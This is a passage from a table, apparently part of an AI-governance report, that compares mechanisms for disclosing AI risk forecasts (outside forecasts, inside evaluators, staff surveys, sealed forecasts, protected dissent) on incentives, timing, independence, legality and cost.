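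| Standard figures that outsiders forecast | Strong for forecasters, weaker for labs | Forecasts at any time, figures perhaps quarterly | Good | Moderate, with strict accounting rules | Voluntary now, and a new law could require it | Low |
| Inside evaluator who publishes a probability | Moderate, and stronger if someone scores it later | Eleven weeks for METR at Anthropic | Good | Poor if the lab picks the evaluator, otherwise fairly good | Legal by contract | High: about half a person-year for METR at Anthropic |
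| Published staff survey or internal market | Moderate, as staff own shares | Days | Good for large groups | Poor if the lab runs it | Surveys are legal, while markets need care over gambling and securities law | Low |
| Sealed forecasts | Weak until there are many scored questions | About a year | Very good until opened | Good, with one file and outside judges | Legal, but the file could become evidence in a lawsuit | Low |
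| Protected dissent | Moderate | Weeks | Moderate | Moderate | Needs the lab's permission in most cases | Low to moderate |
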